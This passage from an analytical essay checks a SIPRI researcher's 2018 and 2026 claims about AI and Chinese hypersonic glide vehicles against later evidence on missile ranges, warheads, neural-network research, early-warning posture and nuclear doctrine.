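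The Chinese wording also suggests this meaning. 全局 refers to the whole of a situation or domain, while the "global" in prompt global strike is 全球, the whole Earth. The word 逼近 may have misled Saalman, because it can also mean to close in on something. The phrase is almost certainly unrelated to how far a glider can fly, and without it she has little technical evidence of global range.

### Autonomy and strategic stability

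In the 2018 chapter, "stability" means stable flight, and Saalman's strategic claims concern deterrence and posture. She also uses "autonomy" narrowly, citing studies of vehicles that fly in formation and coordinate their own guidance. Two neighbouring chapters in Ahmed and colleagues cover the broader question of what commanders might leave to machines.

Elsa Kania, who studies Chinese military technology, examined AI in command decisions. She mentioned hypersonic glide vehicles once, among weapons whose guidance is becoming more autonomous, and warned that the line between human control and autonomy could blur. A weapon might find, follow and attack a target by itself while still carrying out a commander's intention. Some Chinese writers expected battles to become too fast for human decisions. Others, including the head of the military's science and technology commission, thought combining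 human and machine intelligence would work best. Kania judged that there was not enough evidence to conclude that China would remove people from such decisions altogether.

Kania's findings qualify the remark in Saalman's chapter on unmanned platforms that Chinese technical writings hardly discuss keeping a human in the loop. Saalman cites one paper, on data links for drones. Kania also read work by generals and military academics, who discussed the question at length, and engineers may have left it to them.

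Herbert Lin's chapter is about how AI could make a conflict escalate. In one of his examples, a country attacks an opponent's early-warning satellites because they help the opponent locate its conventional missiles. The opponent also uses the satellites to detect nuclear attacks, so it mistakes their loss for the start of one and responds. Lin calls this inadvertent escalation because the attacker did not think its action was escalatory. He does not discuss gliders, but one that might carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead could cause a similar misunderstanding, even if its autopilot did not use AI.

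The SIPRI volume defines strategic stability as a situation in which countries are confident that no adversary could undermine their nuclear deterrent. In the introduction, Saalman describes "strategic time pressure", in which faster fighting forces military leaders to delegate more decisions to machines. She also treats uncertainty about the payload as a danger in itself. This uncertainty might make Washington more cautious, but it could also lead to escalation if a crisis turned violent.

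The volume's final chapter reports a common view that China and Russia want hypersonic vehicles so that they can still strike back despite American missile defence and prompt global strike. It then describes China as adopting a more offensive stance. A Chinese participant at the Beijing workshop suggested how both could be true. China had not changed its policy of no first use, the participant said, but American advances might turn its second strike into a "third strike", which it would have to launch after several successive attacks, if it still could. In that case, China would have to take countermeasures in advance.

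## The evidence from 2019 to 2026

In 2018 Saalman expected China to build longer-range gliders, improve them with neural networks and perhaps arm them with nuclear warheads. Since then, public evidence on range has grown considerably, evidence on warheads is mixed, and there is still little evidence that any Chinese glider flies with a neural network.

### Ranges and warheads

China first displayed the DF-17, a medium-range missile that carries a glide vehicle, at the National Day parade in Beijing in October 2019. *PRC Research on AI-Enabled “Intercept Avoid” Technologies For Hypersonic Missiles* (Osborn, 2026) cites the Pentagon's December 2025 report on the Chinese military, which gives the missile's range as up to 2,000 km. This is close to the longest test flight that Acton had counted by 2016. The Pentagon's previous report said that China had deployed the missile and was adding to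 its stock. It also mentioned a Chinese military expert who said in 2020 that the missile's main purpose was to strike foreign bases and fleets in the Western Pacific.

Those are natural targets for a conventional weapon. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, a Federation of American Scientists survey (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), estimates that China has about 620 nuclear warheads. Its table of missile brigades lists four that operate the DF-17, none with a nuclear role. By contrast, it describes the DF-26, an intermediate-range ballistic missile, as dual-capable, meaning it can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead.

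In *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, Saalman (2026) writes that the DF-17's glider, the DF-ZF, is also dual-capable. Her sources are a web page by the American group Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance and a Chinese article on generative AI in warfare. Both assessments may be right, since a glider that could carry a nuclear warhead may still have only a conventional role. However, the table is better evidence of how China has deployed the missile.

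The August 2021 test came closer to Saalman's prediction. China mounted a glider on a fractional orbital bombardment system, which carries a weapon into low orbit and brings it down before it completes an orbit. Such a weapon could approach the United States from the south, avoiding defences built against missiles crossing the Arctic. Saalman describes the intended missions as "ostensibly nuclear". Taiwan News called the vehicle nuclear-capable and reported that some in Washington had likened the test to a "new Sputnik moment". The test is much stronger evidence of an interest in global range than the journal articles Saalman had relied on, though one test does not show that China has deployed the system.

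The Pentagon estimates that the DF-27, a newer missile that carries a glider, has a range of up to 8,000 km, four times that of the DF-17 and enough to reach Alaska. Elsewhere in his paper, Osborn gives the range as 4,000 miles, or about 6,400 km. Even the lower figure would mean that Chinese engineers had made much of the progress in aerodynamics, heat protection and control that Acton thought a long-range glider would need.

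It is less clear whether the DF-27 carries a nuclear or conventional warhead. The table by Kristensen and colleagues lists it only as a possibility at two brigades. Both brigades are marked as nuclear, but each may instead have an older nuclear missile, so the marking doesn't show whether the DF-27 is nuclear. The distinction matters more for the DF-27 than for the DF-17 because, by Acton's reasoning, only a conventional version would be a new kind of threat to American territory.

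China displayed at least four hypersonic anti-ship missiles, the YJ-15, YJ-17, YJ-19 and YJ-20, at the parade of 3 September 2025. They suggest that China wants fast weapons for a conventional war at sea, but they are not necessarily gliders, because "hypersonic" refers only to speed. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, speculated that another missile, the DF-26D, might borrow design features from the DF-17. A nuclear role for China's gliders would be more plausible if China put one on a missile from the DF-26 family, which can carry nuclear or conventional warheads.

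So far China's nuclear expansion has relied mainly on weapons other than gliders. Kristensen and colleagues describe three new silo fields for intercontinental missiles, more DF-26s, longer-range submarine missiles and a renewed nuclear role for some bombers. The Pentagon estimated the stockpile in the low 200s of warheads in 2020 and in the low 600s in its 2025 report. A larger arsenal is another way to get through missile defences, because the defender may run out of interceptors. Saalman was right that China wanted to defeat those defences, but that did not mean it would rely mainly on gliders to do so.

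### Neural networks and interceptors

Chinese engineers have continued the research that Saalman described. *基于多核融合RBF神经网络的高超声速飞行器自适应滑模控制*, a paper on controlling hypersonic vehicles that cites work from 2024, combines a radial basis function network with adaptive sliding mode control. Saalman listed both techniques in 2018.

In a 2022 proposal from the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, Jiang, Nan, Zhang and Li suggested using reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, to help a glider avoid interceptors. The network would help choose the glider's course, though not its target, whereas the adaptive controllers in Saalman's papers keep a vehicle on the course it has been given.

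Osborn, writing for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre, sees a parallel between this proposal and claims in China's *Global Times* that the DF-17 has become better at penetrating defences. But he doubts that the method has reached deployed weapons. No public evidence confirms it, most of a glider's manoeuvres are programmed before launch, and the *Global Times* has reason to exaggerate.

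The parallel is even weaker than Osborn acknowledges. The newspaper passage he quotes, from September 2025, lists "stronger defense penetrating capability" among the characteristics of the missile China unveiled in 2019, three years before the Nanjing paper. The passage does not mention AI or any later upgrade.

Osborn also doubts that the technology is reliable enough. He argues that an AI system is typically only as good as its database, and that networks with many layers make the problem worse. This argument fits networks that learn from labelled examples better than it fits the Nanjing network, which generates its own training data, according to a passage he quotes. His more persuasive point is that the Nanjing researchers do not necessarily specify which interceptors they have in mind. A network that learns to evade one kind of simulated interceptor may do badly against a real one that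 behaves differently. The American Glide Phase Interceptor, designed to hit gliders before their final dive, is still in development, and Osborn suggests it might arrive in 2029. The interceptor's designers could also try to feed the glider's network false information.

The South China Morning Post reported another proposal, in which Chinese military researchers would use AI to write different positioning software for each hypersonic weapon. They expected large gains in accuracy. The report does not show that China has put such software into a deployed missile. None of this evidence rules out a secret programme that is further ahead.

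### The Air Force Early Warning Academy

Chinese researchers were also using neural networks to defend against gliders. In April 2022 a team at the Air Force Early Warning Academy in Wuhan published a method for predicting a glider's path near the end of its flight from earlier observations. According to Asia Times, it needed no more than 15 seconds on a laptop, and in simulations it worked against weapons flying at up to 12 times the speed of sound. The researchers said it could give air defences about three minutes to respond.

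At that speed a glider travels more than 50 km in 15 seconds and about 650 km in three minutes, so an accurate early prediction would be very useful to a defender. The main difficulty was noise in the raw data from early-warning systems, which could confuse the network and overload the computer. The team added a step to remove the noise and had the network give the most weight to the most recent and important data. The reported tests were simulations, so they do not show how well the method would work with real radars or against deliberate deception.

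Xiong Jiajun, whose work Saalman had cited in 2018 among studies of glider control, was a co-author. The first author, Zhang Junbiao, was a doctoral student and is not the Zhang Kai who wrote with Xiong in the work she cited. *Decomposition ensemble trajectory prediction algorithm for hypersonic vehicle* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2018) lists both Xiong and Zhang Kai in the academy's early-warning intelligence department, so Saalman's "Air Force Prediction Institute" was almost certainly a mistranslation.

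The 2022 work was part of a continuing programme. *Research on Maneuvering State Recognition Method of Hypersonic Glide Vehicle* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) used a neural network to identify the type of manoeuvre a glider was making, to help defenders assess the threat and decide how to respond. In the same year, researchers at the Air Force Engineering University, which is also on Saalman's 2018 list of institutions, published *Intelligent Trajectory Prediction Algorithm for Reentry Glide Target Based on Intention Inference*. There have since been enough papers on the subject for a review article, *Trajectory Prediction Technology for High-speed High-maneuvering Targets*, which calls path prediction a foundation for interception. These studies show that defensive research continued, but not whether it grew faster or slower than research on Chinese gliders.

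### No first use and human control

China's declared nuclear policy has changed much less than its forces. Saalman reports that the white papers on national security (May 2025) and arms control (November 2025) both repeat the pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. Both also say that China keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum its security requires. The November paper calls for better early warning, command and control, "missile penetration, and rapid response" to deter nuclear attacks and threats. It therefore presents the ability to penetrate defences as part of deterrence, whereas Saalman had treated it as a sign of offence.

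Most of these goals are not new. According to Richter and Tom, China's 2015 military strategy already gave priority to early warning, command and control, and rapid response for the same purpose. Saalman had expected the concept of active defense to change, but she does not return to it when she discusses the 2025 papers. She argued in 2018 that changes appeared in technical journals before they reached official doctrine, so the lack of an announcement does not disprove a shift. But seven years later, she cites no doctrinal change that would confirm one.

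China's official wording on human control of weapons has changed more than once. In a December 2021 position paper for the United Nations, China said that humans must control "relevant weapon systems" and be able to suspend them at any time. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The November 2025 white paper again referred to "relevant" weapons, without explicitly mentioning nuclear ones. China has not endorsed the 2023 or 2024 international declarations on responsible military AI, the second of which emphasises human control over nuclear use.

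Saalman sees the return to the broader phrase as a sign of continuing ambiguity. The phrase could easily include nuclear weapons, so using it does not withdraw the 2024 commitment, though it does not repeat it either. Either way, a commitment about the decision to launch would not prevent China from using a neural network in a glider's autopilot, which operates only after that decision.

### A counterstrike before impact

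The more important change may be how quickly China could retaliate. According to Richter and Tom's summary of the Pentagon's 2025 report, China uses large radars and infrared satellites to detect incoming intercontinental missiles, so that it can launch a counterstrike before the first nuclear warhead explodes. This early-warning counterstrike posture would reduce the danger of an undetected attack, which most worried the Chinese authors Saalman cites.

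It would also make a false alarm more dangerous. A country that launches on warning relies on its sensors instead of waiting for an explosion to confirm the attack. If the alarm is false, what it intends as retaliation will be the first strike, whatever its policy.

The United States tries to reduce this risk by requiring two different kinds of sensor, usually infrared satellites and radars, to confirm an attack. Richter and Tom think that China probably lacks such a rule, although it has both kinds of sensor. They point to Chinese research that uses AI to combine the data into one assessment. If a faulty satellite reported an attack with near certainty while the radars detected nothing, the American rule would stop the process. A combined score might still be high enough to set off the alarm, and an officer who saw only the score would not know that the sensors disagreed.

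Combining sensor data can also help by compensating for errors in one sensor and keeping the system working if another fails. Richter and Tom acknowledge that they cannot determine with high confidence which rules China follows, and they think China is unlikely to automate retaliation. But they note that a director at a Rocket Force research academy received praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control. In 2024, Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, argued that higher readiness among the major powers would make false alarms more likely.

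For now, the way China stores its warheads limits how much of its force could respond so quickly. Kristensen and colleagues believe that China keeps nearly all its warheads separate from their launchers. They estimate, with considerable uncertainty, that about 34 might have been on missiles in January 2026. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, many of them probably at higher readiness.

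### Saalman's 2026 survey

In February 2026 Saalman published a SIPRI survey of AI in Chinese, Indian and American nuclear forces, based on official documents and on technical, media and industry reports. Her claims about gliders are stronger in some parts of the survey than in others. In a passage on AI in nuclear systems in the executive summary, she writes that China "has integrated precision-guidance and manoeuvrability" in the DF-26 and in hypersonic glide vehicles. A reader would naturally conclude that these weapons already use AI.

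Saalman is much more cautious in Chapter 3, which should provide the evidence. She writes there that AI "has the potential to enhance" the guidance of Chinese missiles, and that as gliders join the dual-capable force, the chances of adding AI "increase exponentially". She calls the DF-27 "a prime candidate for AI enhancement". She explains why AI would be useful in a glider but does not identify one that has it. In her conclusion, she returns to the stronger claim and mentions China's "applications of AI in HGVs" (hypersonic glide vehicles) as an established fact, although Chapter 3 supports only the weaker claim that China could use AI in them.

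As an example of AI research on gliders, Saalman cites the Early Warning Academy's work on predicting their paths, directly after a sentence about making gliders more manoeuvrable and better able to avoid interception. Yet her source, the South China Morning Post's *Chinese researchers say they have developed AI to predict course*, quotes the researchers on the value of such predictions for "aerospace defence interception". As in 2018, she used the academy's defensive research to illustrate the development of gliders.

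Saalman also reused some of her earlier material on swarms in the survey, citing the 2019 book edition of her white paper chapter and again mentioning bee colony algorithms and hypersonic vehicles flying in "autonomous formation". Her other source for this passage is a 2017 paper by Qiang and Duan on "pigeon-inspired optimization". Its title describes a search method for estimating a vehicle's aerodynamic parameters, not for coordinating several vehicles in flight, so a single glider could use the result.

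Saalman's larger argument has changed. In the survey's section on gliders, she writes about AI in general and does not mention neural networks. She no longer compares the numbers of defensive and offensive papers or claims that China's research has shifted from one to the other. In 2018 she saw a strong potential for a nuclear payload in the future, but she now describes it as an existing option for the DF-ZF. She also gives more attention to Chinese experts who worry that AI could weaken deterrence or lead to accidental escalation, and notes that Western writing informs their analyses. She now aims to describe the uses of AI in all three countries in comparable terms, so that their governments have something specific to discuss when they negotiate confidence-building measures.
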